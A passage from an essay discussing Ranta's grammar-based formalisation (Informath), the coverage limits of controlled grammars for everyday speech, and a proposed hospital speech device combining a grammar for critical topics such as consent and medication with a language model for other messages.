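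Ranta notes that formal proofs are 10 to 20 times as long as ordinary ones, so a readable version should drop at least 90 per cent of the material. A grammar can guarantee that each remaining sentence expresses its part of the proof, but someone still has to decide which steps the reader needs. Someone would have to make the same kind of decision for a system that summarised a patient's full medical record.

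The most serious objection for everyday speech is coverage, because nobody can list everything a person might want to say. Informath can guarantee a translation for every formal statement only because a formal language has a closed, known list of constructions. The patient cannot use the grammar to complain about the soup until somebody adds a term for soup, and people who use speech devices often want to say things that no one predicted. Even within mathematics, Ranta describes full coverage of ordinary language as a distant goal. According to the 2022 paper, much of Wikipedia's content is not in any database, and some of it may be impossible to formalise.

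A hospital could benefit from a grammar that covers only consent, pain, allergies and medication, where a wrong word does the most harm. Patients could use a language model for everything else. The device would have to show the patient whether the grammar or the model had written each sentence, since both would be spoken in the same voice. It must also let patients spell out messages the grammar can't express, such as wanting the sedative only if a particular doctor gives it, instead of making them settle for the nearest sentence the rules allow.
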